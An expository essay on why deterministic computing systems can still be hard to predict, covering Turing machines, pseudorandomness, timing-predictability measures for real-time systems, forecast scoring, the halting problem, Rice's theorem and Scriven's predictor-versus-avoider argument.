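# Predictability and unpredictability in deterministic computing systems

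## What determinism settles and what it leaves open

A computing system is deterministic when its starting state and its input fix every later state and every output. Most everyday software is deterministic, or is meant to be. A spreadsheet gives the same total each time it adds the same figures, and a programmer hunting for a fault relies on it recurring under the same conditions. But people often fail to foresee what deterministic programs will do, even when they know how the programs work, and mathematicians have proved that some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method. Logic, the theory of computation, the physics of chaos, and cryptography each supply part of the explanation.

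Some of the confusion comes from dictionary definitions that combine determinism with predictability. Black (2004), in *deterministic algorithm*, an entry in the *Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures* hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as an algorithm whose behaviour "can be completely predicted from the input". FOLDOC's *deterministic* (1995), an entry in an online dictionary of computing, also explains the word by exact prediction. Black's wording combines a claim about the machine, that a given input allows only one output, with a claim about knowledge, that a person or program could name that output before the machine produces it. Black's note under the definition makes only the first claim, that the same input gives the same results every time. A separate NIST glossary also defines the word by the same inputs always producing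 the same outputs, and doesn't mention prediction.

The output of any deterministic algorithm that finishes can be predicted in principle, in the sense that anyone with the input and the rules could work it out. But working it out may take every step that the algorithm itself takes. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper while a calculator does the same computes the answer a second time, probably after the calculator has finished, so she has not predicted it.

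Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, separate determinism from predictability to answer engineers who hold that statistics cannot describe software's failures because software is deterministic. They reply that uncertainty about what a program will do is enough to make statistics useful, however the program works internally. They define a program as deterministic if its starting memory and the inputs so far fix the contents of memory at every stage. This definition has the advantage of covering programs that never finish, such as one that controls a power station until somebody switches it off.

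### A machine small enough to trace by hand

A deterministic algorithm needs a set of states, an input, and a transition rule that gives exactly one next state for each combination of present state and input. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a machine of this sort with three states, whose whole transition rule fits in a small table. A wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it still with a lever, and a lamp lights in only one of the wheel's three positions.

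| Lever | Next state from q1 | Next state from q2 | Next state from q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Holding the wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 |

Suppose the wheel starts at q1 and the lever is released for one second, holds the wheel for the next, and is released again for the third. The wheel moves to q2 in the first second and stays there in the second, and the lamp is dark both times. In the third second the wheel moves to q3 and the lamp lights. Repeating the same lever movements from q1 gives dark, dark, lit again. Starting from q2, they give lit, lit, dark, so the lamp's behavior depends on the wheel's starting position as well as the lever. Black's note accounts for this by defining "input" broadly. For an algorithm that keeps information from one input to the next, "input" means all the input since the algorithm left its initial state.

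Real computers differ from the wheel mainly in how many states they have. This is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two alternatives, so two bits distinguish four states, and in general the number of bits is the logarithm to base two of the number of states. Turing put the wheel at about 1.6 bits and the computer then working at Manchester at about 165,000, which means 2^165,000 states, a number some 50,000 digits long. Nobody could write out a transition table with that many columns. A program instead states the rule compactly, so that one short instruction ("add the number in this position to the number in that one") replaces an astronomical number of table entries. Without a table, however, nobody can look up the machine's state many steps ahead. One has to apply the rule repeatedly or find some regularity that makes this unnecessary.

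To prove general results, mathematicians remove the limit on memory. Turing's 1936 paper *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, which founded the theory, introduced "automatic machines", now called Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines one as a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, a starting state, and a transition function. The machine reads one square of an endless tape at a time. The transition function uses the current state and the symbol on that square to determine which symbol to write there, which way to move, and which state comes next. One example uses only two rules. In state q1 on a blank square, it writes 0, moves right and goes to q2. In state q2 on a blank square, it writes 1, moves right and goes back to q1. After three steps the tape reads 010, and the machine continues forever.

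Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that anything a procedure can compute, a Turing machine can compute too. Turing machines have unlimited tape and time, so a proof that none can do a job also rules out every real computer. But a proof that a Turing machine can do a job does not show that a real computer can. According to the encyclopedia entry, some functions a Turing machine can compute may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

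### Choice, chance and stored seeds

A nondeterministic algorithm allows more than one step at some points and, by definition, always takes the right one. Black (2020), in *nondeterministic algorithm*, explains that the idea has nothing to do with randomness. To find a name in an unsorted list, an ordinary program checks the entries one by one, while a nondeterministic algorithm goes straight to the correct place. Such algorithms are used for analysis and specification, and a deterministic program can simulate one by trying every allowed step in turn.

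That replacement can be slow, as measured by how its running time grows with the size of the input. A running time is O(n), read "order n", if for large inputs it stays below some fixed multiple of the input's size n. The search through the list is O(n) because twice as many names take about twice as long. Exponential running times grow much faster. A program that must try both options at each of 30 choices has about a billion paths to follow, and with 60 choices it has about a billion billion. According to Black's entry, turning a nondeterministic algorithm into a deterministic one may cause an exponential slowdown of this kind.

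A specification can also leave some choices open. Ladkin and colleagues note that the official standard for the programming language C does not fix the meaning of every legitimate statement and leaves some to the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. Two compilers may then produce programs that behave differently from the same source code, although each program can be deterministic.

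Randomised programs are a different case because chance enters while they run. Turing's example is an instruction to throw a die and put the result into a numbered place in the store. The starting state and input may then no longer determine the output, unless the throws count as input. The result can still be predictable. For example, a program that shuffles a list before sorting it can take different steps on each run, but it always produces the same sorted list.

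Most programs that seem to use chance have no random element. *Pseudorandom Numbers* (Lagarias, 1992) describes the normal practice, in which a program uses "random-looking" bits that a deterministic generator produces from a small initial supply, the seed. If the seed is stored in the machine's memory, it is part of the starting state and the program is deterministic. The program makes the same "random" choices in the same order each time it is restarted with the same seed. An observer who cannot see the seed cannot easily tell that the program is deterministic. Turing had already remarked that observing a machine does not normally reveal whether it has a random element, since a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π would look much the same.

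Whether software counts as deterministic therefore depends largely on what one includes in its state. Ladkin and colleagues list conditions that real software must meet before the same inputs reliably produce the same results. The hardware must have no intermittent faults, and the system must not keep data from earlier sessions or consult a clock. It must also be free of race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first; they attribute the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine to such a fault. Part of the list is stricter than their definition requires, because stored data could count as starting state and a clock reading as input. Timing and faults are harder to treat as state or input, and even a language model can answer a repeated prompt differently if the hardware adds the same numbers in another order.

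### Laplace's demon

*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902) is a famous source of the idea that a fixed future is a knowable one. It is the English translation of a book that grew out of a 1795 lecture. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse these data. For this intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace saw astronomy as a feeble approach to such an intelligence, and thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

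The demon has exact data and unlimited computation, and it stands outside the world it predicts. Real predictors are part of the world, so their own calculations are among the events they must forecast. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* illustrates how much data the demon needs: if influences travel no faster than light, determining what happens to one person a month from now requires knowing the state of everything within a light-month of her. According to the entry, nineteenth- and twentieth-century mathematics showed that no finite intelligence, and not even an infinite one that is part of the world, could have the computing power to predict the future of a world like ours. The entry also notes that some parts of a world could be highly predictable even if that world were not deterministic, and concludes that for finite agents determinism and predictability are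 "simply not logically connected at all".

Computers are much easier to predict than the universe. Turing judged prediction "rather nearer to practicability" for them. His machines jump between clearly separate states, so a slight error in measuring a switch does no harm as long as one can tell on from off. A wrong digit in the store, however, may change everything that follows. An engineer can often copy the full contents of a computer's memory, which gives her exact data, and she can study the machine from outside without disturbing it. She can therefore have two of the demon's three advantages, but she still lacks the third, unlimited computation.

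### Prediction by running a copy

Turing concluded that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, given the transition table of any discrete-state machine, can mimic that machine so well that a questioner could not tell the two apart. An exact copy of a deterministic machine always reproduces its behaviour when given the same starting state and inputs. Every deterministic machine is predictable in that sense, so anyone who calls one unpredictable must mean something narrower.

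People often call a deterministic system unpredictable because they cannot get its results early enough. A copy that starts at the same moment as the original and runs at the same speed produces each result at the same time. To forecast the original, the copy must start earlier or run faster, and it needs the inputs in advance. If a person will decide tomorrow when to pull the lever on Turing's wheel, a copy of the wheel cannot provide that decision today.

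The amount of computation required can also be an obstacle to prediction. Suppose the wheel starts at q1, nobody touches the lever, and we want to know whether the lamp will be lit after a million clicks. The wheel takes eleven and a half days to click that many times. Tracing the table by hand takes a million steps, or O(n) steps for n clicks. But the wheel returns to its starting point every three clicks, and a million divided by three leaves a remainder of one, so the wheel will be at q2 and the lamp will be dark. The length of this calculation depends on the number of digits in n, so it is hardly longer for a billion clicks than for a million. For many deterministic processes, nobody knows of any such regularity, and the only known way to find the millionth state is to compute every state before it.

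The predictor may also lack the hidden state. Someone who sees only the lamp can still assign a probability distribution to the wheel's position, which is a list of the possible positions with a probability for each, adding up to one. At first each position gets 1/3. If the lamp is dark, q3 is ruled out and the other two positions get 1/2 each, so the chance that the next click lights the lamp is also 1/2. After that click the observer knows the position, because a lit lamp means q3 and a dark one means q2. With a machine that has 165,000 bits of state, the observer may remain uncertain for much longer.

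The probabilities here describe what the onlooker knows, since nothing in the wheel is random. Laplace understood all probability this way. In his example, there are three urns, A, B and C. Two hold only white balls, one holds only black, and someone is about to draw from C. The chance of drawing a black ball is 1/3 for a person who knows nothing more, 1/2 for one who knows that A holds white balls, and 1 for one who knows that both A and B do, though the contents of C never change.

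Ladkin and colleagues use the same reasoning to apply statistics to software whose inputs arrive with known frequencies. A payroll program might, for example, fail on every record of a person born on 29 February and on no others. If birthdays are evenly spread, a manager who does not know whose record comes next can still expect about one failure in 1,461. She can use that rate to decide how many staff to keep ready for corrections, even though she cannot say which record will fail. Whether that counts as predicting the program depends on what she wanted to know.

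## Predictability as a relation between a machine, a predictor and a standard

Whether the payroll program is predictable depends on who is predicting it as well as on what they want to know. A colleague with a list of the employees' birthdays, a faster computer, or a willingness to accept a rougher answer might be able to predict what the manager can't.

A prediction task has five parts: the question, the predictor's information, the resources she may use (such as memory and computing power), the deadline for her answer, and the score required for success. A machine is predictable relative to a task if some predictor reaches the required score within these limits.

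### One program under several tasks

A program stores a whole number x between 0 and 15. At each step it prints L (for "low") if x is below 8 and H (for "high") otherwise. It then multiplies x by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. If x starts at 0, it becomes 3, then 2, then 13, and passes through all sixteen values before returning to 0. The program prints LLLHLLLLHHHLHHHH and repeats this sequence forever. With a different starting value, it joins the same cycle at a different point.

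Suppose an observer knows the rule but not the value of x. She watches the program print five letters, then has a minute with pencil and paper to name the sixth, and she must never be wrong. She can do it because any run of five letters occurs at only one place in the cycle, so she can work out x. Four letters would not always be enough, since LLLH occurs twice, followed once by L and once by H. With five letters the program is completely predictable for her, and she can name every later letter too.

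If she has to name a letter without having seen any, she can only guess. Eight of the sixteen values of x print H, so if all starting values are equally likely, any guess has an even chance. She also fails if she sees every letter but can remember only the latest one, which is a limit on her resources. Her best policy is then to predict the same letter again, which is right at ten of the sixteen steps. If the program prints a million letters a second, she has a microsecond to find her place in the cycle before the sixth letter appears. That is too little time for a person with a pencil, though a computer chip might manage it.

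Whether a machine counts as predictable can also depend on the required score. The observer who remembers one letter is right 62.5% of the time, so she passes if the standard is 60% and fails if it is 65%.

Finally, someone could ask when the next letter will appear instead of which letter it will be. The rule for x doesn't help with this, because the timing depends on how fast the processor multiplies and what else it is doing, so an observer who predicted every letter correctly may still be unable to predict the timing.

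People often call a system predictable or unpredictable without stating every part of this relation. Ladkin and colleagues make the predictor's limits explicit when they call a pseudorandom generator "resource-constrainedly unpredictable", because working out its next number may need more computing power than anyone has.

### Deadlines and running times

Some engineers mainly want to predict how long a program will take. A real-time system, such as a car engine controller, must produce the right results on time. Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990), in *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?*, observe that all designers of such systems want them to be predictable, and that the word has several meanings in the field. They call a system predictable if someone can show or prove that it meets its requirements, under stated assumptions about matters such as failures and workload.

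Their simplest example is a system that begins to handle any interrupt, a signal that makes the processor leave its current work and attend to something else, within 30 microseconds. The system is predictable with respect to that requirement, but nobody can yet guarantee that a task will finish by its deadline, because another interrupt may delay it. If at most two interrupts can overlap, interrupts of the same type arrive at least 100 microseconds apart, and each one starts a task that needs 5 microseconds and has a deadline of 100 microseconds, then every task finishes in time, because two 30-microsecond waits and two 5-microsecond tasks take 70 microseconds in total. The engineer can prove more about the same machine only because she knows more about its surroundings.

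Her proof gives an upper limit on when each task will finish rather than the exact moment, and an upper limit is enough to meet the requirement. Similarly, Stankovic and Ramamritham describe a system with 25 independent, regularly repeating tasks that together never need more than 69% of the processor's time. A well-known scheduling method then guarantees that every task meets its deadline, even though the system decides the order of the tasks as it runs.

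Such guarantees can require designers to give up speed and flexibility. In another example, a system has 100 regularly repeating tasks, but only 25 are critical, meaning that a missed deadline could cause a catastrophe. The designers treat all 100 as critical and give them a fixed timetable. To be sure of the longest time each task can take, they leave out the cache, a small fast memory that speeds up most programs but makes their timing vary. The system meets every deadline as long as the assumptions hold, but it is completely inflexible. Stankovic and Ramamritham think this approach will not work for a system such as a team of robots on Mars. There they would keep the absolute guarantee for critical tasks but accept a percentage guarantee for the rest, for example that 97% of noncritical tasks with strict deadlines finish on time. On this view, a system can count as predictable even if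 its environment is not deterministic.

To guarantee that a task meets its deadline, an engineer needs an upper limit on its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take from any starting state with any input. Timing many runs does not provide this limit because, according to the survey *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, there are usually too many possible executions to try them all, and the longest observed time will generally be below the true maximum. The engineer can instead analyse the program and the processor mathematically, but Wilhelm explains in *Timing Analysis and Timing Predictability* that such an analysis of a non-trivial system cannot be exhaustive either, so some uncertainty about the system's behaviour remains. A safe analysis must allow for whatever it cannot rule out, so its limit may be higher than the true maximum.

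In 2004 Lothar Thiele and Reinhard Wilhelm proposed one of the first definitions of timing predictability. *Time-Predictable Computing*, by Kirner and Puschner, summarises it as a measure of how pessimistic the analysis is. If a program takes between 80 and 100 processor cycles (ticks of the processor's clock), but the best available analysis can prove only that it takes between 60 and 130, the pessimism is 30 cycles at the upper end and 20 at the lower. A better analysis would reduce both figures and, by this definition, make the program more predictable, even though neither the program nor the processor had changed.

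Grund, Reineke and Wilhelm (2011), in *A Template for Predictability Definitions with Supporting Evidence*, wanted predictability to be a property of the system itself, whatever methods people have for analysing it. Their template asks anyone who defines a kind of predictability to name the property to be predicted, the sources of uncertainty, and a measure of how good a prediction can be. For timing, the property is the program's running time, and the uncertainty comes from not knowing the hardware's starting state or the input. The measure is the shortest running time divided by the longest:

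$$Pr_p(Q,I)=\min_{q_1,q_2\in Q}\;\min_{i_1,i_2\in I}\;\frac{T_p(q_1,i_1)}{T_p(q_2,i_2)}$$

Here Q is the set of possible hardware states, I is the set of possible inputs, and T_p(q, i) is the time that program p takes when it starts in state q with input i. The two minimums tell us to choose the pair of runs that makes the fraction smallest, which puts the fastest run on top and the slowest underneath. A value of 1 means that every run takes equally long. Suppose the program that takes 80 to 100 cycles has two possible inputs and two possible starting states:

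| Starting state | Cycles with input A | Cycles with input B |
|---|---|---|
| Data already in the cache | 80 | 90 |
| Cache empty | 88 | 100 |

Its timing predictability is 80/100, or 0.8. We can also calculate how much each source of uncertainty contributes. If the input is the same in both runs but the state can differ, the smallest ratio is 90/100, or 0.9. If the state is the same but the input can differ, it is 88/100, or 0.88. An engineer who can find out only one of the two in advance should therefore choose the input, which leaves a slightly narrower range of times.

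The answer can differ for another property of the same program. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. Programmers often write ciphers to run in constant time, which in practice means that the running time does not depend on the secret data, so an eavesdropper cannot learn about the key by timing them. Suppose that on some simple processor the time does not depend on anything else either, and the cipher always takes exactly 1,000 cycles. Its timing predictability is then 1, the best possible value. If the cipher is a good one, somebody without the key still cannot predict the scrambled message any better than by guessing, while somebody who has the key and the message can compute it exactly. Whether the cipher is predictable therefore depends on whether one means its timing or its output and, for the output, on who is predicting.

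The ratio does not show whether a program will meet its deadline. A program that takes between 5 and 100 cycles scores only 0.05, but it meets a 100-cycle deadline as reliably as the program that scores 0.8. Kirner and Puschner therefore treat variation as one part of predictability. They measure stability, using the same ratio of shortest to longest time, and how easily and accurately someone can analyse the system. They then raise each measure to a power that reflects its importance and multiply the two results. When only the worst case matters, they set the power for stability to zero, which removes it from the formula.

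Kirner and Puschner also disagree with Grund and colleagues about whether to leave out the methods of analysis. They hold that a system has high timing predictability only if people can calculate its timing efficiently, so its predictability can improve when somebody finds a faster method. The two definitions apply to different predictors. The ratio describes the uncertainty left to someone who knows every possible running time but not which state and input will occur. Kirner and Puschner's predictor is an engineer who must first calculate those times with the tools she has. Their definition is more useful to an engineer certifying a car's brakes, because she can't use a worst-case time that nobody can calculate. The ratio is better for comparing two processor designs, because it does not favour the one people have studied longer.

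### Predictability relative to a class of predictors

Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009), in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, put the predictor into the definition explicitly. They consider endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is any rule that guesses each digit using only the digits before it. One then chooses a class of allowed predictors, F, and finds out how often the best of them is wrong. The definition is

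$$I(a;F)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\min_{f\in F_m}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(f(a)_i\oplus a_i\bigr)$$

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the guess f(a)_i differs from the true digit a_i and 0 if they agree, so the sum counts the mistakes in the first n digits, and dividing by n gives the error rate. The sets F_1, F_2, F_3 and so on form a hierarchy in which each set contains the one before it, and together they make up the whole class. One takes the best predictor in one of these sets, follows its error rate as the sequence gets longer, and then repeats this with larger and larger sets.

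The order of these steps matters. For any thousand digits, there is a predictor that has those digits stored in it and makes no mistakes. If one could search an infinite class for the best predictor of each stretch, one could always find such a predictor, and every sequence would seem perfectly predictable. With a finite set of predictors and an ever longer sequence, the stored digits run out. Macleod and colleagues show that the final value depends on the class but not on how one divides it into sets.

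Their example is the binary expansion of π. A program can calculate the digits one after another, so the error rate is 0 if the class contains all computable predictors. A finite-state machine, such as Turing's wheel, has a fixed number of internal states and so lacks the growing memory that the calculation needs. They conclude that such a machine will make errors and that π therefore has a different value for the class of finite-state machines.

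The first half of that conclusion is easy to prove. If a finite-state machine stopped making mistakes, it could from then on produce the digits of π by itself. But a machine with a fixed number of states and no outside input eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself, whereas the digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern. The machine must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. This does not prove that its error rate is above zero, because the mistakes could become rarer and rarer. Most mathematicians expect every block of digits to appear in π as often as it would in a random sequence, which would make the error rate of every finite-state machine 1/2, but nobody has proved this.

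Macleod and colleagues call their quantity the "predictability" of a sequence, but it is an error rate, so 0 means perfect prediction. The worst value is 1/2, because the classes of predictors they consider include one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and one of these is right at least half the time. Later in the paper they call the same quantity "unpredictability", which fits it better. Lower values are better, unlike the timing ratio, where 1 is the best score.

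For the program that prints L and H, there are four predictors whose guess can depend only on the latest letter: always guessing L, always guessing H, repeating the latest letter, and guessing the other letter. Their error rates are 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.625, so the value for this class is 0.375. For the class of predictors that can use the last five letters, the value is 0.

The value can also change with the question. Macleod and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first two digits of every three are 1 and only the third varies. If the third digits follow no pattern that the predictors can use, the best predictor gets half of them wrong, or one digit in six overall. Comparing the first two digits of each group and writing 0 if they match gives a new sequence that is all 0s, so its error rate is 0. Somebody who needs to know only whether those two digits match can predict every digit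 of the new sequence, even though she cannot predict the original.

### Degrees of success

An error rate treats every wrong guess alike, but a forecaster who gave rain a 55% chance on a dry day has done better than one who was certain of it. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that prediction is graded, and that everyday talk of "successful" and "failed" predictions hides this. He illustrates the point with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to judge weather forecasts:

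$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

There are n occasions, each with r possible outcomes. The forecaster gives outcome j a probability p_ij on occasion i, and E_ij is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between p_ij and E_ij over all outcomes and occasions, divided by n. With two outcomes, such as rain and sun, it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible forecasts.

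Tabatabaei Ghomi compares four forecasters over ten days, on all of which it rains.

| Forecaster | Days forecast correctly | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 of 10 | 90% | 0.66 |
| Demon | 0 of 10 | 100% | 2 |

Cautious and Bold expect the same weather every day and differ only in how sure they are. When Cautious gives rain 60% and sun 40% and it rains, her squared errors are 0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 0.32. When she is wrong, they add up to 0.72. If she is right on six days and wrong on four, her average is 0.48. Bold does very well when she is right, scoring 0.02, but she scores 1.62 when she is wrong, and her average over the same ten days is 0.66.

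More generally, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of c scores 1.2(1 − c)² + 0.8c². This is lowest when c is 0.6, so the score rewards calibrated forecasters, whose 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave rain and sun 50% each would score 0.5. Cautious does only slightly better, and Bold does worse, even though she picks the right weather more often than not.

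But a good score does not always show knowledge. It rained every day, so a forecaster who said "certain rain" every morning out of habit would have matched Archangel's score. Telling the two apart would require a period with some dry days.

Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that different tasks need different scores. If the temperature turns out to be 14 degrees, a forecast of 14.5 should score higher than a forecast of 16. A score might also reward forecasters who can predict a year ahead, or who succeed in many climates and not only in rainforests, where rain is easy to predict. Even the best scientific predictions are never perfectly precise and certain, and do not extend indefinitely, so he concludes that failing a perfect standard doesn't make something unpredictable. He uses this point against philosophers who infer unpredictability from the lack of a computational shortcut.

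The Brier score separates the observers of the letter-printing program more finely than "predictable" and "unpredictable" do. The observer who has seen five letters scores 0. The one who remembers a single letter, and gives a 62.5% chance that it will be repeated, scores about 0.47, only slightly better than the 0.5 scored by someone who knows nothing and says 50% each time. Whether 0.47 is good enough depends on how the forecasts are used. They could make money for a gambler who bets on thousands of letters at even odds, but they would be useless to someone who has to get one particular letter right.

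### Whether unpredictability is merely subjective

If predictability depends on the predictor and the standard, it may seem purely subjective. Tabatabaei Ghomi comes close to this view when he writes that the degree of predictability depends on the subject's goals and capacities as well as on the thing predicted, and speaks of the "subjective aspects of predictability". This subjectivity is a serious problem for some philosophers, who had hoped to use unpredictability to identify an objective kind of phenomenon in nature.

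Facts about a relation can still be objective. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion. An observer who can use only the latest letter can be right at no more than ten of the sixteen steps, which anyone can confirm by trying the four possible rules. People choose the task according to their interests, but the machine and the limits of the task then determine whether any predictor can succeed. Macleod and colleagues even prove some relationships between sequences that hold for every class of predictors satisfying a few general axioms.

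The objection is stronger for measurements of resources. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes an attempt by the philosopher Paul Hovda to measure how much computation it takes to derive a phenomenon. Hovda conceded that the amount may depend on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as a step. A limit of "a thousand steps" therefore means little without specifying the kind of machine. This is a reason to state the limits carefully, especially when a predictor only just succeeds or fails.

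Saying that a predictor can succeed may mean either that a successful predictor exists or that somebody has one. The method of looking at five letters would work even if nobody had noticed it. If existence is enough, discovering the method shows that the program was predictable all along. Kirner and Puschner would say that the discovery made it more predictable. Both usages are reasonable, but they can give opposite answers about the same machine at the same time, so a claim that something is unpredictable should make clear which it means.

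The existence of a correct predictor is too easy a test if the task contains only one case. Suppose the program is about to print H, and the task is to name that letter. A predictor that always outputs H succeeds without any information about x or any calculation. To exclude such accidents, the task has to require a single predictor for a range of cases. If it covers all sixteen starting values, the predictor that always outputs H is right about the first letter in only eight.

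## Undecidable questions and machines that react to a prediction

For some questions, no single predictor can give the right answer for every program and every input, however much time and memory it gets. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. This is often easy. A program that counts to ten stops, and a program that keeps adding 1 forever does not. But nobody knows whether a program will stop if it checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A method that solved the halting problem for all programs would also settle the conjecture.

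*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that there is no such method. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". A program can take its own text as input, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code. We can therefore use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If the answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops at once.

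When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer for this case is "halts" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. Anyone who had H could easily write D, so the assumption that H exists must be false.

The same construction works against any real program that tries to do H's job and always gives an answer. The program's text can be used to build a D that it gets wrong. Another predictor may be right about that D, but it will be wrong about the D built from its own text. The proof therefore does not produce a single program that every predictor gets wrong.

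Textbooks usually credit Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. He proved that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit because the question about a given symbol can easily be translated into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

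### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program computes squares, returning 9 for 3, 16 for 4, and so on. To find out whether program a halts on input i, someone could write a new program t that takes a number n, runs a on i, and then returns n². If a halts on i, t computes squares. Otherwise, t never returns anything. Checking t with the tool would therefore reveal whether a halts on i, which no algorithm can determine in general. A similar construction works for any other property the theorem covers, such as returning 0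 for every input or giving the same outputs as some reference program.

The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, which anyone can answer by reading the program. It does not cover running time either, because two programs can compute the same squares at very different speeds. Some questions about running time are also undecidable, but each needs its own proof.

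Software engineers can work within this limit by using a tool that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that raises false alarms but never misses a fault of a certain kind. They can also accept only programs written in a restricted form. Many programming languages, for example, require the programmer to declare the type of data each variable holds, and the compiler rejects any program whose declarations conflict. It rejects some programs that would have run without error, but the ones it accepts are free of that kind of mistake.

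### What undecidability leaves predictable

Undecidability always concerns an infinite collection of cases. Any single case has a trivially correct predictor, either "always say halts" or "always say runs forever", just as the single letter H did. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that several algorithms may each predict halting correctly for a broad range of programs and inputs, although no single algorithm covers everything. A scientist who accepts the proof can still predict the particular process she is studying.

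A time limit also removes the difficulty. To find out whether a program halts within a million steps, one can run it for a million steps. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* explains that each step of a deterministic system may be computable, while the undecidable questions concern what happens over unlimited time. Running a program also partly answers the question of whether it ever halts. An observer will eventually see the program halt if it does, but until then she may not know whether it ever will.

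She would know if she had an upper limit on how long a program of that length can run before halting. Such a limit exists for each length, because only finitely many programs have that length. But no algorithm can calculate it for every length, since that would solve the halting problem, and the limit grows faster than any computable function. A related quantity, the busy beaver function, is the largest number that a program of size n can produce before it halts. For one simple kind of machine, Svozil gives its values as 4, 6 and 13 when n is 2, 3 and 4. When n is 8, it is greater than 10^44.

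The halting problem is decidable for any real computer that receives no new input, because its memory is finite and it must eventually either stop or start repeating itself. The Manchester machine of 1950, which had 165,000 bits of memory, would do one or the other within 2^165,000 steps. That is too many steps to run, so the practical obstacle to predicting such a machine is the amount of computation needed, not undecidability.

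### An avoider who copies the predictor

The program D contains a predictor and does the opposite of whatever it predicts. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar idea to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if physics is deterministic. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reconstruct the argument with two characters, a predictor and an avoider. Its premises are roughly these:

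1. The avoider has a choice to make, and wants above all not to be predicted.
2. He plans to work out what the predictor will predict and then do something else.
3. He knows all the relevant facts and laws, and makes no mistakes in calculation.
4. He can do enough calculation to reproduce the prediction before he has to choose.
5. The predictor also has perfect knowledge, makes no mistakes, and can do enough calculation to finish her prediction.

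Any prediction the predictor reaches will therefore be false, because the avoider will find out what it is and act differently. Foreseeing this and reversing her prediction does not help, because he will reproduce the final version however often she reverses it. The argument also works if the avoider is a suitable robot.

According to Lewis and Richardson, Scriven needs the fifth premise but never stated it. Without it, the predictor's failure might show only that she was not good enough to predict this avoider. They also object that the fourth and fifth premises may be incompatible. The amount of calculation each person needs depends on how much the other does, because each has to predict the result of the other's calculation. Scriven assumed that there is some pair of amounts at which both can finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason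 to accept it.

One can check their objection with two programs, a predictor and an avoider. The avoider is now a machine that must output 0 or 1 before a deadline, and each program has the other's full code. Suppose that simulating one step of the other program takes ten steps, and outputting a prediction or inverting it takes one more. If either program runs out of steps before its simulation gives an answer, it outputs 0.

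| Machine's steps | Predictor's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,001 | The predictor follows the machine to the end and is right |
| 100,011 | 10,001 | The machine reproduces the prediction, inverts it, and the predictor is wrong |
| 100,011 | 1,000,111 | The predictor follows the machine to the end and is right |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | Neither finishes, and each falls back on 0 |

With 1,000 steps, the machine can simulate only the predictor's first 100 steps before it runs out of time and outputs 0. A predictor with 10,001 steps can simulate all of this. In general, if the predictor needs T steps, the machine needs 10T + 1 steps to defeat her, enough to reproduce all T and then invert the answer. The predictor then cannot simulate the machine to the end, so she has to guess, and the machine inverts her guess. If copying took no extra steps, the machine would need T + 1.

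The side with enough extra computation therefore wins. The two sides cannot both finish, because each would need more than ten times the other's steps. The Compatibility Premise is therefore false in this example. In the last row, neither side has a large enough advantage, and the predictor is right only because both fall back on the same digit.

A quicker method of prediction would not change this, since the machine could copy that method too. A machine with 100,011 steps can defeat any predictor that answers within 10,001. The same idea is behind the time hierarchy theorem, which establishes that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. A related imbalance underlies Vinge's principle, that one cannot foresee the exact moves of an agent more capable than oneself.

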